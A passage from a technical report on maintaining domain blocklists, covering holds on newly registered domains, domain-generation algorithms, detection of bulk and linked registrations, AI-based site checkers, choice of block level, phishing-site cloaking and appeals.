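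However, the harmful share of the new domains people try to open can differ a lot from the harmful share of all new domains. Nobody on a given network will visit most of the 197,460 harmless ones, whereas phishers send out links to theirs. DNSFilter similarly argues that users seldom need a brand-new site they didn't know about beforehand, and that an administrator can add any they do need to an allow list. The company puts registrations at about a million a month, roughly a seventh of Spamhaus's count, but its argument doesn't depend on that number. The argument is weaker for the public, who have no administrator to ask when a new shop or conference site won't open. Blocking is less of a problem for a browsing agent that can use another source.

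Before blocking anything, a maintainer can run the hold in report-only mode for a few weeks and check a sample of the visits it would have stopped to estimate how many were legitimate. The maintainer can also use the trial to count the malicious domains the hold would have stopped that existing lists had not already blocked.

### How long a hold needs to last

Mashood and Nabeel's measurements of domain age suggest that a longer hold would cover more attacker-created domains, but it would also block more domains at once. A one-day hold from registration would have covered only 7.4% of attacker-created domains until they first appeared on VirusTotal. A one-week hold would have covered 29.9%, and a 32-day hold between 30% and 50%. Extending the hold from a week to 32 days would therefore add at most 20 percentage points of coverage, while keeping more than four times as many domains blocked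 at any moment.

These percentages understate the benefit of a hold because they include only the domains it would have blocked for the whole time before VirusTotal saw them. If an attacker starts using a domain the day after registration and stays unnoticed until day 60, a 32-day hold stops the first month of the attack, but the percentages exclude that domain. It is unclear how often this happens because the ages include any time the domains sat idle.

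Research by Sharad Agarwal and Marie Vasek at University College London suggests that criminals often set up a phishing site as soon as they register the domain. Spamhaus's *Supporting researchers* (2025) summarises their work, which used Spamhaus's passive DNS to analyse more than 15,000 new phishing domains over ten months. They found that 89.45% of the domains were active for less than two days. If that activity begins at registration, a 24-hour hold blocks each of those domains for more than half the time it is active. But the researchers chose to study newly registered domains, so their results can't show how many phishers wait before using a domain.

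In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) followed phishing domains of all ages from July 2021 to October 2024. Among those that attackers had registered themselves, the median time from registration to detection was 16.3 days, so a 32-day hold would have blocked more than half of them until they were detected. The researchers' rough sorting method treats a name without any English word as random-looking and therefore malicious, so this group probably includes some hacked sites with names in other languages. Such sites tend to be older, so the true median may be shorter.

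A hold only has to last until the maintainer has found and judged the domain. DNSFilter found that malicious domains took an average of just over ten days after registration to appear in a threat feed, and some took much longer. If a network relies on such feeds and holds domains for only 24 hours after registration, these domains are reachable for an average of about nine days before they are listed. A maintainer who checks new domains within hours can use a short hold and release harmless sites sooner.

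If a list finds new domains through daily zone files, on average half of a 24-hour hold has passed before it takes effect, and transient domains escape the hold entirely. Certificate logs and passive DNS reduce both problems. Blocking every domain that is missing from a record of older ones would remove the delay, but it would also block any established site missing from the record.

A hold based on a domain's age does not block hacked sites on old domains. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* found that criminals had registered 77% of the domains used in phishing, so such a hold would miss the other 23%.

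### Registering early and waiting

Attackers can look up the blocking period on the same product pages that customers read, and the simplest way to evade it is to buy a domain and wait until the period ends. Rose and Aaron report that some criminals already wait for months.

State-backed groups have waited much longer. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders got into organisations through a software company's updates. They had registered the domain they used to control their malware in 2018 and barely used it until March 2020, when traffic to it rose about 165-fold, according to Unit 42's *Strategically Aged Domain Detection*. Two domains used by the Pegasus spyware were registered in 2019 and drew about 15 lookups a day until July 2021, when traffic jumped 56-fold in a day. A 32-day hold would have expired long before either campaign.

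Unit 42 responded with a detector for such jumps. It scores each domain's activity from passive DNS and treats the lowest 75% as dormant and the top 5% as highly active. It flags domains that move quickly from dormant to highly active, because traffic to a legitimate new service usually grows gradually. In September 2021 the detector flagged around 26,000 domains a day, of which 3.8%, or nearly 1,000, were malicious.

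Unit 42 notes that 3.8% is about three times the 1.27% it found among new domains, but the two figures are based on different definitions. The 3.8% figure counts a domain as malicious if even one scanner on VirusTotal flagged it, and it includes grayware, which is unwanted but not clearly malicious software. The 1.27% figure, from 2019, covered only malware, phishing and command-and-control. The 26,000 domains had also just shown a suspicious burst of traffic, so the comparison shows that a sudden burst on a quiet domain deserves a check, whatever the domain's age, but it doesn't establish that old domains are riskier than new ones.

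Another way to counter attackers who wait before using a domain is to start the block period when the domain is first observed, so the idle months don't count. Unit 42's *Detecting Emerging Network Threats From Newly Observed Domains* describes a second detector that Palo Alto Networks built on this principle in 2022. Every hour it identifies domains that the company has never seen carrying traffic, about 2.6 million a day. That is more than ten times the number of domains sold daily, so most can't be new registrations. Machine-learning models then examine each domain's registration record, lookups and hostnames.

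The models flagged about 2,323 domains a day, or 0.09%. On average, these domains first carried traffic 5.57 days after registration, after a 24-hour hold from registration would have ended. The usual wait may be shorter, because a few very old domains can raise the average, and 152 of the flagged domains had been dormant for over a year.

Within 30 days, Palo Alto Networks or another company on VirusTotal had confirmed 37.11% of the flagged domains as malicious. The detector therefore blocked about 1.7 unconfirmed domains for each confirmed one, while a blanket hold would block 78 harmless domains for each malicious one at Unit 42's 2019 rate. On average, the detector caught the confirmed domains 4.79 days before any other company did. Selective blocking is easier on innocent owners, but these figures don't show how many malicious domains the models missed. A blanket hold, while it lasts,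 blocks every malicious domain on its list of new domains.

Attackers can get round an observation clock too, by looking the domain up themselves a day or two before the campaign. DomainTools makes this harder with a feed of "newly active" domains, which have reappeared in traffic after at least ten days unseen. An attacker could stay off that feed by looking the domain up every few days, though the jump in traffic when the campaign began might still expose the domain. Attackers can also buy an old domain, so Unit 42 and DNSFilter restart the clock when a domain changes owner.

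Waiting out the block also creates problems for attackers. Registrars sometimes catch card fraud within hours, so a domain bought with a stolen card may be taken down before even a one-day block ends. Attackers who pay with their own money can wait, but they have to buy domains weeks before using them and keep enough in reserve to replace each one that gets blocked.

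## Names generated by algorithm and domains registered in bulk

Operators who expect to lose domains need a steady supply of new names and usually generate them with a program. If the malware on victims' machines contains a copy of the program, researchers can extract the algorithm and calculate the names in advance. If the operator keeps the program private, defenders see only the registered domains and have to look for patterns in the registrations.

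### How a domain-generation algorithm works

Malware on an infected machine has to reach its operator's server to receive commands. Early malware contained the server's name or address, so anyone who examined a copy could block the server. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020) explains how malware writers avoided this with a domain-generation algorithm (DGA). The infected machine and the operator run the same algorithm on the same starting values, which may include the current date, so both get the same list of names, sometimes thousands a day, without communicating. The machine tries the names and ignores those that don't work, so the operator needs to register only one.

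If a rule produces 1,000 names a day, the operator pays for one registration, but a defender has to block all 1,000. Blocking 900 of them achieves nothing if the operator registers one of the other 100. Partial coverage is more useful against phishing, where blocking 90% of the sites prevents a good deal of it.

Every infected machine carries the DGA, so researchers who recover it can set the date forward and list the names in advance. A few DGAs prevent this by using starting values that nobody knows beforehand. Bedep, for example, uses exchange rates, so a defender can't calculate its names any earlier than the operator can.

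### Blocking Avalanche's names in advance

Avalanche was a criminal hosting service that supported 21 malware families and controlled an estimated one million machines. In November 2016, authorities from 30 countries shut it down, arresting five people and taking 260 servers offline. To stop the infected machines from finding a new server, investigators calculated the domain names that the malware would generate over the following year, and registries refused to register them.

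The investigators repeated this every year, with about 850,000 names each time. In 2019 they looked five years ahead and processed almost 2 million names, bringing the total to more than 4.3 million. The work had to continue because blocking a name doesn't remove the malware. In January 2020, infected machines at over two million IP addresses were still trying to reach Avalanche.

Nearly all the calculated names were unregistered, but a few thousand already had owners, some of them innocent. Nymaim, one of the malware families, generates short random names, including arbres.com ("arbres" is French for "trees"). Nymaim also contained the real domain of the car rental company Sixt, because some malware sends traffic to reputable domains to get past filters. Prosecutors had to sort the registered names by hand. The table leaves out registered names that security organisations already controlled,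 and its last row relies on the classification by Le Pochat and colleagues.

| Round | Registered names to sort | Innocent | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,542 | 1,397 | 1,145 |
| 2018 | 1,416 | 1,014 | 402 |
| 2019, covering names up to 2024 | 5,998 | 4,945 | 1,053 |

In every round, most of the owners were innocent, so a maintainer who copied the whole calculated list into a blocklist would have blocked at least a thousand legitimate domains each time.

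The researchers built a machine-learning model to take over most of the sorting. It relied on how each owner had registered and run the domain, and the most useful clues involved timing. The researchers couldn't visit the domains, because that might have warned the attackers, or look for malware traffic, because the names weren't due to be used yet. People still judged the hardest cases. The combination of model and human review was 97.6% accurate on the 2017 and 2018 rounds and cut the manual work in 2019 by 76.9%. At the same accuracy, it would have misclassified about 144 of the 5,998 domains in the 2019 round.

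A blocklist maintainer can follow a similar procedure, listing unregistered names at once and checking only the registered ones. Each entry can expire when the malware stops generating the name. Nymaim's names are valid for a day, but those of another family, Tiny Banker, stay valid indefinitely. If someone registers a listed name, the maintainer has to check whether the buyer is the malware's operator or someone unrelated.

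Malware writers can also generate far more names. The C version of Conficker, a worm that spread from late 2008, produced 50,000 a day. Security companies and ICANN had to organise registries around the world to keep its operators from registering any of them. Blocking the names on one network is much easier, since the blocklist maintainer needs only the recovered algorithm and room for 50,000 temporary entries a day.

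Avalanche combined its DGAs with fast flux, which rapidly switches a domain's address record among many infected machines that relay traffic to the real server. Fast flux makes a list of IP addresses outdated almost at once, but the domain name stays the same, so a blocklist entry for the domain still works.

### Generated names that the operator buys in full

Barnett's *RDGAs*, a report for the security company Infoblox, describes a different use of generated names. In what he calls a registered DGA, the operator keeps the program private and registers all the names it produces. Victims' machines don't have to generate the names, so the domains can be used for phishing, spam, scams or advertising as well as malware. Researchers have no copy of the program to analyze, so they can only collect the domains and try to work out the pattern.

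Some generated names follow patterns regular enough to recognise. Hancitor, malware that arrived in e-mailed documents, used control domains that looked like strings of nonsense syllables. The pattern was hard to see from the three names in one sample, but a longer list showed that the generator kept reusing sequences such as "di" and "ha". In 2018 Infoblox built a statistical model of these names and combined it with the operator's registration habits to block new domains before the attacks began. Barnett doesn't report how many domains this caught or how many legitimate ones it blocked. Such a model can only recognise a name after the operator has registered it, whereas a recovered rule can be used to list next month's names in advance.

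Infoblox detected over 2 million registered-DGA domains between October 2023 and April 2024, about 11,000 a day, and sorted them into roughly 52,000 groups by likely operator. The largest network, which Infoblox named Revolver Rabbit, had more than 500,000 domains in .bond alone. Most consisted of a phrase and a five-digit number, such as "yoga-classes" followed by 35904. Infoblox found some of these domains in over forty samples of the malware XLoader, and some of the domains appeared to control the malware.

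After publication, Infoblox verified that Revolver Rabbit was an advertising network. The network drops its domains when a campaign ends, and neither company could tell whether criminals had then used some of them. Infoblox had correctly attributed half a million domains to one owner but had misjudged the owner. An advertiser that abandons so many domains may also partly explain .bond's 0.5% renewal rate, which complicates the TLD's bad reputation.

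### Finding the rest of a batch

Buying hundreds of domains by hand is slow, so bulk buyers usually have a program place the orders through a registrar's API, and the registrations come seconds apart. In *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, ICANN researchers Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues used this timing to sort 16.6 million gTLD domains registered between January and March 2025. They first grouped domains by registrar and nameservers, then looked within each group for runs in which each registration came within five seconds of another.

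This placed 42% of the domains in batches, but unrelated customers using the same large registrar at the same moment can also form a run. The researchers therefore kept only batches of 10 to 1,000 domains with similar names, such as those that shared pieces of text, an unusual length or an unusual mix of digits. The stricter test left 16% of all new domains in batches, 24% of those reported for phishing and 46% of those reported for spam. The share was only 14% for domains that control malware, perhaps because attackers take more care to hide the domains they most need to keep.

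One registrar, Realtime Register, compared a sample of the batches with its customer accounts. Every batch of ten or more domains belonged to a single account holder, while smaller batches did so less consistently. The test confirms that the method finds common ownership, at least at that registrar, but doesn't show that the owners were criminals.

Once one domain in such a batch is confirmed as malicious, a maintainer can block the rest. In one example, somebody registered a series of numbered .sbs domains on 2 January 2025. Of the ten that the paper lists, one was on a blocklist that day, seven were added over the next six days, and two never appeared. Blocking the whole batch after the first report would have stopped all ten.

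Across the whole dataset, 79,000 blocklisted domains led to another 289,000 registered in the same batches. Blocklists later added 23,000 of these, but the other 266,000 (92%) didn't appear on any list the researchers followed during the study. A manual check of some of these batches found no false positives. Still, those 266,000 domains had no independent confirmation, and a single bad domain is weak evidence against several hundred others. As a possible safeguard, Cheadle and colleagues suggest blocking a whole batch only after blocklists have added a minimum share of it, such as 10%.

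### What ICANN's study of linked domains found

The same team tested a broader version of the method in *Associated Domain Analysis Using Public Data*, which ICANN published on 6 October 2026. They started from newly registered gTLD domains that blocklists had added between 24 and 30 September 2025, about 4,000 a day, and searched for others linked to each one. OSIR's *ICANN* (2026), a blog post by a registrar, lists the three methods they used and the share of reported domains for which each found a link:

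| What the linked domains had in common | Share of reported domains with a link |
|---|---|
| Registrar and nameservers, with registrations seconds apart | 16.1% |
| Registrar and nameservers, with registrations hours apart | 32.6% |
| IP address and nameservers, first in use within hours of each other | 17.6% |

The third method can connect domains from different registrars. Domains often share a server or registrar by coincidence, so the researchers also compared the names. ICANN's *Associated Domain Discovery* (2025), a set of slides on the work in progress, describes a classifier they trained on pairs they had judged by hand. Its features include the length of the names, the number of words and digits, and the number of other registrations around the same time.

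Together, the methods found at least one linked domain for 56.4% of the reported domains. The share was 57% for phishing domains and 43% for malware and botnet domains, though that sample was small, according to Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden*.

Only 4.6% of the reported domains could have been caught before the blocklists added them, partly because many registries sent ICANN their registration data just once a week. The newest registry contract requires at least daily delivery, and the team used a model to estimate that the share would be 10% if the data arrived within 30 minutes. Faster data alone can't raise it much further, because the method needs a listed domain to start from. The method can't give early warning of a domain that was registered alone, was the first in its group to be reported, or was added to blocklists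 at the same time as the rest of its group. Cheadle and colleagues had earlier estimated that with immediate data, 23,000 out of 102,000 malicious domains (23%) could be detected earlier, but they counted only domains registered in batches.

Linked-domain searches may therefore be more useful for finding domains that blocklists miss than for finding domains before blocklists add them. How many they find depends heavily on which campaigns are running. One campaign in ICANN's sample used an algorithm to generate names of six letters and digits in a single TLD, and registered them in bursts, some of more than 6,000 domains. One listed domain from such a burst leads to thousands of unlisted ones, which raises the average for the whole sample. With the narrowest method, each domain from a commercial blocklist led to an average of 2.53 unlisted domains, but only 1.54 after the researchers removed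 this campaign. For domains from free lists, the average fell from 4.39 to 0.99. A maintainer can expect the lower averages in an ordinary week.

These additional domains are suspects, since the study didn't establish that every linked domain was malicious, as CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations* notes. Honest buyers also register domains in bulk, for reasons that Deacon's *Bulk Registrations Uncovered* says include brand protection, marketing campaigns and domain speculation. OSIR, which sells automated registration and so has an interest in defending it, gives the example of an agency that buys forty variations of a client's brand in one afternoon. ICANN's method would start from such a purchase only if one of the forty domains had already been reported for abuse. That could happen if a hacker broke into one of them, so a maintainer should check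 whether the reported domain was compromised before expanding the search.

Registrars can link domains with much more certainty because they can see which account bought each one. The *DNSAM PDP Initial Report* (2026) from GNSO, the ICANN body that develops policy for gTLDs, proposes that registrars investigate linked domains after a confirmed case of abuse. Commenters broadly supported the checks but wanted safeguards against action based on weak links, according to CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*. If the proposal becomes binding, a maintainer who reports one domain to its registrar with good evidence could get the buyer's other domains suspended too.

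### Linking domains with AI agents

The evidence in these searches is scattered across several databases, and following it takes an analyst's time. *PhishLumos* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) uses a team of AI agents built on large language models to do this work. The agents start from one phishing address and look up its scan history, past IP addresses and certificates. A supervising agent decides which lead to follow next. The system then writes a search rule that describes the whole campaign and tests it on a small sample to see whether it picks up unrelated sites.

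The researchers tested the system on 103 campaigns with 6,020 phishing addresses, which analysts at Japan's national incident response team had verified between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated scanners couldn't retrieve the phishing content at 77% of these addresses because of cloaking or errors, so a method that reads pages would have had little content to analyze. The agents found on average 93% of the addresses in a campaign, and all of them in the median campaign. Each starting address took about a minute and cost about 25 US cents.

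The median lead was 192.8 hours, or eight days, but this can't be compared directly with ICANN's 4.6%. ICANN compared its method with blocklists, which are largely automatic, while Chiba and colleagues used the date on which a human analyst verified each address. Some blocklists may have added those addresses days before the analyst verified them. To check for false alarms, the researchers also tested 1,000 safe addresses, including those of companies and top-ranking websites. But all the phishing addresses came from known campaigns, so the test can't show how often an isolated phishing site would lead the agents to harmless neighbours.

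### Predicting abuse at registration

Some detectors judge a domain from its registration details alone, without waiting for a related domain to be reported. The choice of registrar is informative because criminals look for low prices and few checks. *INFERMAL* (2025), a statistical study of phishing domains, links each dollar of discount to 49% more malicious registrations, free services such as web hosting to 88% more, and strict registration rules to 63% fewer. Five registrars accounted for half of the blocklisted domains created in 2025, and at one registrar nearly 88% of new registrations ended up on a blocklist, according to CircleID's *Cybercriminals Are Driving Significant Domain Name Market Demand*.

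Palo Alto Networks' *Detecting and Preventing Malicious Domains Proactively with DNS Security* describes a detector that combines such signals. It scores each new domain on the past record of its owner, registrar and nameservers. It also groups domains with identical registration details and treats those in large groups as suspicious. Language models trained on known good and bad names then detect words such as "secure" and "alert", or random strings. In December 2020 the detector flagged about 500 of the roughly 20,000 new domains it examined each day.

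In one case, somebody registered a domain on 13 November 2020 and later used it to control malware. The detector flagged it because every other domain from the same owner had been malicious. The first recorded lookups came on 16 December, and a public scanning service that combines many security companies' verdicts began blocking the domain on 24 December. A 32-day hold on new domains would have ended the day before those lookups, so the owner's record was more useful than the domain's age in this case.

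Palo Alto Networks reports that its detector caught malicious domains an average of 9.25 days before the public scanner did. Speed matters because 62% of the lookups came in the first ten days of activity, and the scanner covered only 17% of the traffic in the first ten days after registration. But the company defined "malicious" by its own detector's verdicts, so the results can't show how often the detector was wrong. A harmless domain that it wrongly flagged counts as one the scanner missed, and a malicious domain that it overlooked isn't counted.

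The same problem affects the comparison for large campaigns. Among groups of more than 500 domains, the detector flagged 21% of the domains, about five times the scanner's rate. In Palo Alto Networks' biggest example, a network of adult sites, the detector flagged 9,544 of 11,831 domains and the scanner flagged 498. Many security companies may not class such sites as malicious. The detector also relied partly on knowing who owned a domain, which registrars now usually hide.

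### Publishers who need to be found

A DGA works because its visitors are programs that can calculate the next domain name. Human readers can't do that, so a publisher of weapons-relevant material who changes domains has to tell them the new address, perhaps through a search engine, a messaging channel or a link on another site. A maintainer can watch the same places and learn the new name when the readers do. Lists of domain names calculated in advance will therefore rarely be useful for maintaining a weapons-relevant source list.

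Searching for linked domains could help more. A publisher who expects to be blocked might buy a few spare names in one order, or number a series of mirror sites. After confirming one domain, the maintainer can look for others registered around the same time with the same registrar and nameservers. Such an order would probably contain fewer than ten domains, and Cheadle and colleagues found batches of that size unreliable, so a person would have to open each candidate, which wouldn't take long with so few.

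Predicting at registration which domains to block is a poor fit for a weapons-relevant list, which may have too few entries to train a model. Palo Alto Networks could learn from a large stock of confirmed malicious domains. Phishers also return to cheap registrars because they use up domains quickly. Someone who keeps one domain for years saves little by using a cheap registrar, so their registration may look like anyone else's.

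## Checking candidates, choosing what to block and removing old entries

Searches for new and linked domains produce candidates for blocking. A maintainer has to judge whether each one is harmful, choose how much of its address to block, and later notice when the reason for the block no longer applies.

### How a domain gets onto Spamhaus's list

The Domain Blocklist (DBL) is Spamhaus's list of domains with poor reputations. It covers domains that bad actors own and legitimate ones that they have hijacked, according to Spamhaus's *Domain Blocklist (DBL)*. Spamhaus tracks about 280 million domains every 24 hours, so a person is unlikely to be the first to check a new one. An automated system analyses a large part of the world's e-mail and tests the domains in it against rules that a team of specialists maintains. A domain must match several criteria before the system lists it, according to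 Spamhaus's *Frequently asked questions*.

Spamhaus doesn't disclose the criteria, which makes them harder to evade but can leave an innocent owner unsure what to fix. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation* does list the kinds of evidence used, such as who owns the domain, where and when they registered it, which servers it uses and how people have used it. A domain with no history starts with a poor reputation, and being on a network that tolerates spam also harms a domain's reputation. Neither fact proves much alone, since honest new businesses also start without a history and may share a server with a spammer. Requiring a domain to match several criteria helps keep these businesses' domains off the list.

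Stith (2024), in *Policy in Action*, a talk for network operators, describes the result as a score in shades of grey and adds that context matters in the decision to list. In his example of researchers stepping in, Spamhaus's investigators found that a range of 1,024 IP addresses on the network of KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, hosted malicious material. They put the range on a separate list of IP addresses and then discovered thousands of scam domains hosted in the range, with new ones still arriving. Adding each domain by hand would have left gaps in protection, so the researchers looked for attributes that the known domains shared. The system then listed every new domain that fitted the pattern. Stith doesn't say how many harmless domains the pattern caught.

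The system keeps re-evaluating each entry and drops it when the domain stops matching the criteria. Researchers can also remove an entry by hand.

### Blocking a page, a hostname or a whole domain

An ordinary DBL entry covers every hostname under the listed domain. That suits a domain an attacker bought, but a hacked site or hosting platform needs a narrower entry.

| Where the harmful content is | What to block | Reason |
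|---|---|---|
| A domain the attacker bought | The registrable domain | The attacker controls every hostname under it |
| A hacked site | The hostname | Other hostnames under the domain may be clean |
| A customer's site on a hosting platform | The customer's hostname | Unrelated customers have their own hostnames under the same domain |
| A file or form on a service where all customers share one hostname | The page | A hostname entry would block every customer |

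Spamhaus used to list the whole domain even when its owner was a victim. Miller (2021), in *Hostnames coming to Spamhaus Domain Blocklist (DBL) for increased accuracy*, gives the example of Wix, which gives away websites under wixsite.com. One hacked site there would have put wixsite.com on the list and blocked millions of others. In February 2022 Spamhaus began listing only the hostname in such cases. Mail filters that shorten every hostname to its registrable domain before querying the list can't match these entries, so their operators had to change the settings to benefit.

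Spamhaus also gives these entries their own reply codes. When a mail server looks up a domain, a reply ending in 2 means spam, 4 phishing, 5 malware and 6 botnet control. For an abused legitimate host, the corresponding codes end in 102, 104, 105 and 106, and 103 marks an abused redirection service, such as a link shortener. A user can therefore reject mail that links to an attacker's own domain but quarantine mail that links to a hacked shop's website.

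Abusix, another blocklist operator, follows a similar policy. It normally lists the whole domain so that spammers can't evade the blocklist by switching hostnames, but it lists only the abused hostname on services that give users free hostnames. For link shorteners and file-sharing services, it lists individual links.

The choice of which domain level to block affects a large share of phishing. CircleID's December 2026 analysis covers 29,300 phishing indicators (web addresses, domains and IP addresses) first seen between 15 July and 20 October. Of these, 9,169 were on hosting, site-building or storage platforms. Google's services accounted for 38.8% of the platform cases, Cloudflare's for 25.7% and Vercel's for 11.4%, and adding GitHub Pages brings the total to 83%. A list that can block only registrable domains must either miss the phishing in these 9,169 cases or block the whole platform.

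Another 67.3% of the indicators were on a domain of their own, but the data don't show which of these domains attackers registered and which they hacked. According to *Phishing Landscape 2026*, a series of posts on Interisle's latest data (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026), attackers registered about three quarters of phishing domains in recent years. If that share also applied here, blocking the whole domain would suit only about half of all the indicators. This is a rough estimate because one source counts indicators and the other counts domains.

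The proportion of compromised domains also depends on the TLD. *Characterizing and Mitigating Phishing Attacks at ccTLD Scale* analysed more than 28,000 phishing domains over up to ten years and found that 80% of attacks in the country-code TLDs it studied used compromised domains. Attackers impersonating a national company often registered a lookalike name under that country's TLD, while those impersonating an international company used whatever site they could break into. A maintainer should therefore be slower to block a whole domain under a country-code TLD.

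A fixed list of platforms to treat with care would soon be out of date. In Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024), platforms that offer hostnames to customers hosted 24% of phishing attacks. The number of these attacks fell in the 2025 study, largely because phishers used Google's Blogspot less, and rose again in 2026 as phishers moved to other providers. Strutt and Piscitello attribute the platforms' appeal partly to their trusted names, since many companies allow any address under a domain such as pages.dev.

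Smaller platforms are easier to block by mistake. On 25 September 2025, Google Safe Browsing blocked all of statichost.eu, a small hosting company's domain, for about six hours after phishers set up sites there. In *Google Safe Browsing incident*, Selin (2025), the company's founder, describes deleting the phishing sites that Google had identified and requesting a review. The company now puts customers' sites under a separate domain, statichost.page, and has applied to add it to the Public Suffix List, which names the suffixes under which unrelated people hold hostnames. A blocklist maintainer can use the list to choose automatically which level of a domain name to block, but it doesn't include every platform, and statichost.page was still waiting to be added when Selin wrote.

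Entries for single pages cause the least collateral damage but are the easiest to evade. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) studied 1,300 phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for setting up fake sites. They found that 140 kits (10.7%) copied the site to a new random address under the same hostname and redirected visitors there, so an entry for the old address no longer matched. For such kits, the maintainer has to block the hostname.

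Blocking a whole hostname is sometimes impractical. *TraceScope* (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes a scam that used Google Forms to collect names, addresses and US Social Security numbers. Its hostname, docs.google.com, also serves a vast number of ordinary documents, so a resolver can't block the form alone. A browser can, and so can a browsing agent if its developer makes it check the full address before loading each page.

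### How sites hide from checkers

The maintainer can only judge what a site shows, and many phishing sites use cloaking to give suspected checkers harmless content or an error.

Ousat and colleagues studied 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023 and found that 600 (46%) turned away visitors from particular IP addresses. Many of these addresses belonged to security companies, search engines and universities. Some kits looked up the visitor's internet provider or checked how the browser identified itself, and others admitted only visitors from one country. These defences were often crude, and 126 kits had identical sets of evasion files. Another 284 kits (22%) had no evasion at all.

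A checker with an ordinary browser and a home internet connection in the target country would therefore get past many of these kits. Ousat and colleagues caution that their sample may lack more sophisticated kits that went undetected. The kits are at least three years old, and phishers may have improved them since.

Some kits returned a "page not found" error to unwanted visitors, so an error doesn't prove that a site is down. Zhang and colleagues saw this in early 2026, when e-mail security analysts sent them 111 suspicious web addresses over two weeks. Forty were offline. Of the 71 live sites, 18 refused a standard automated browser but opened normally for a person. The published detection rates imply that 46 of the live sites were phishing sites, including 12 of the 18 that refused the automated browser. A maintainer who trusted that browser would have wrongly marked about a quarter of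 the live phishing sites as offline.

Spamhaus finds hacked websites by watching internet traffic for spam and botnet activity, which a cloaked page can't hide. It doesn't scan the sites because it considers scanning a poor way to find many of these hacks. A site that only publishes documents produces no such traffic, so a checker has to read it.

### What AI checkers can do

TraceScope, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, divides an analyst's work between two AI agents. The first opens the suspicious site in a real browser on an isolated machine. For up to 60 seconds it acts like a victim, clicking buttons and filling in forms with an invented name, password and payment card, while the system records the screen and network traffic. The second agent never visits the site. It searches the recording for evidence of each attack technique on a checklist and must cite a specific item for every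 finding. A person can therefore review the decision later, even if the site has disappeared.

The researchers tested TraceScope on 708 live web addresses, of which 241 were phishing addresses from PhishTank, a public feed, and 467 were harmless ones from popular websites. TraceScope had a precision of 0.94 (the share of flagged sites that were phishing) and a recall of 0.78 (the share of phishing sites that it flagged). This works out to 187 phishing sites caught, 54 missed and 12 false alarms. The best of three older systems, which judge a single snapshot of a page, had a recall of 0.25.

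TraceScope's precision would be much lower on a typical stream of new domains. Phishing sites made up 34% of the test set. If they made up 1% of 10,000 candidates, TraceScope would catch about 78 of the 100 at the same error rates but also flag about 254 harmless sites, so roughly three in four of its alarms would be false. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend TraceScope for sites that users have reported or a simpler filter has flagged as suspicious, not as a first filter.

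TraceScope did less well on the 71 live sites from the analysts, catching 30 of the 46 phishing sites and wrongly flagging two of the 25 harmless ones. The older systems caught at most five. One difficulty is that some sites make visitors pass a test before showing anything. In the larger experiment, TraceScope caught only two of 12 phishing sites with such a test. It misread a minus sign as a plus in one case and typed "77" for seven plus seven in another. Some sites kept presenting new tests even after correct answers.

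The median cost was 24 US cents per address, and the most expensive 1% cost $1.73 or more. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a two-minute check by an analyst paid $40 an hour costs $1.33. The saving is smaller if a person must also review every alarm, which the base-rate calculation suggests is necessary for a broad stream of candidates.

A weapons-relevant source list needs a checker that can judge a site by its subject. AI-Sinkhole, a system that blocks AI chatbots during exams, has a similar checker. *Fighting AI with AI* (Kassa, Bonacci and Wang, 2026) describes the system, which is designed to collect candidates from news sites, software repositories and the network's own lookup logs. A crawler summarises each site's text, and a small language model running on a laptop classifies whether the site offers a general-purpose chatbot and gives a short reason. The system then adds the chatbot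 sites to a DNS blocklist and removes them after a set time.

The researchers tested three models on 63 chatbot sites and 63 others, in seven languages. Each model classified 85.7% of the sites correctly. Judging by its scores, Llama 3 missed 16 chatbot sites and wrongly flagged two of the others. Some sites detected the crawler, and the models misjudged some services that resell access to several chatbots. Two models that reason at length before answering took about twice as long as Llama 3 and were no more accurate.

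These results may overstate how well the method works. The test included well-known names such as chatgpt.com, which a model can recognise without reading the page. Kassa and colleagues also refined their instructions by studying the models' answers, which may have fitted the instructions to the test sites. Their separate blocking trial stopped all 63 chatbot sites, but they had entered the correct list by hand, so the trial tested the DNS software and not the models.

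Some of the harmless sites in the test discussed chatbots without offering one. A weapons-relevant list needs a similar but harder distinction, because a news report or policy paper on a weapon can share most of its vocabulary with a document that would help someone build it. An AI checker could discard the many candidates unrelated to the subject. An expert should decide the close cases, at least until the maintainer has measured the checker's errors on a sample that experts have judged.

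### Appeals and relisting

Every blocklist includes some domains by mistake, so domain owners need a way to get an entry removed. Spamhaus takes removal requests for its DBL through a free online form, and it may block people who abuse the form. Once Spamhaus approves a removal, the change takes a few minutes, although some users' copies of the list may keep the old entry for up to 24 hours.

Spamhaus's DBL automatically relists a removed domain if it detects the same behaviour. Spamhaus warns owners of hacked websites that it will quickly relist a domain if hacked pages reappear, and that after too many relistings it will refuse removal until the owner shows that the problem is fixed. This puts pressure on owners to close the security hole as well as delete the visible pages.

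Automatic relisting also repeats mistakes. *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025) describes how Google Safe Browsing blocked every site under immich.cloud, the domain of the open-source photo program Immich, in October 2025. Google had flagged test versions of the program on a few hostnames, perhaps because they looked like copies of the official demonstration site. The team explained that it owned both, and Google lifted the block within a day or two. When a developer created another test version, Google blocked the whole domain again. The team planned to move its test sites to a separate domain.

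A maintainer can prevent this by recording the outcome of each appeal and the reason for it, and having the automatic system check that record before relisting a domain. The exception should cover only what the reviewer examined. If Google had recorded that Immich may run copies of its own program under immich.cloud, the next test site would have stayed reachable, and Google would still have blocked a page imitating a bank.

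### When to recheck an entry and let it expire

Appeals correct only the mistakes that owners notice. Someone who buys a lapsed domain may not know it is on a blocklist, and an outdated entry harms them as much as one that was always wrong. Maintainers should therefore treat outdated entries as seriously as missed sites and look for them without waiting for complaints.

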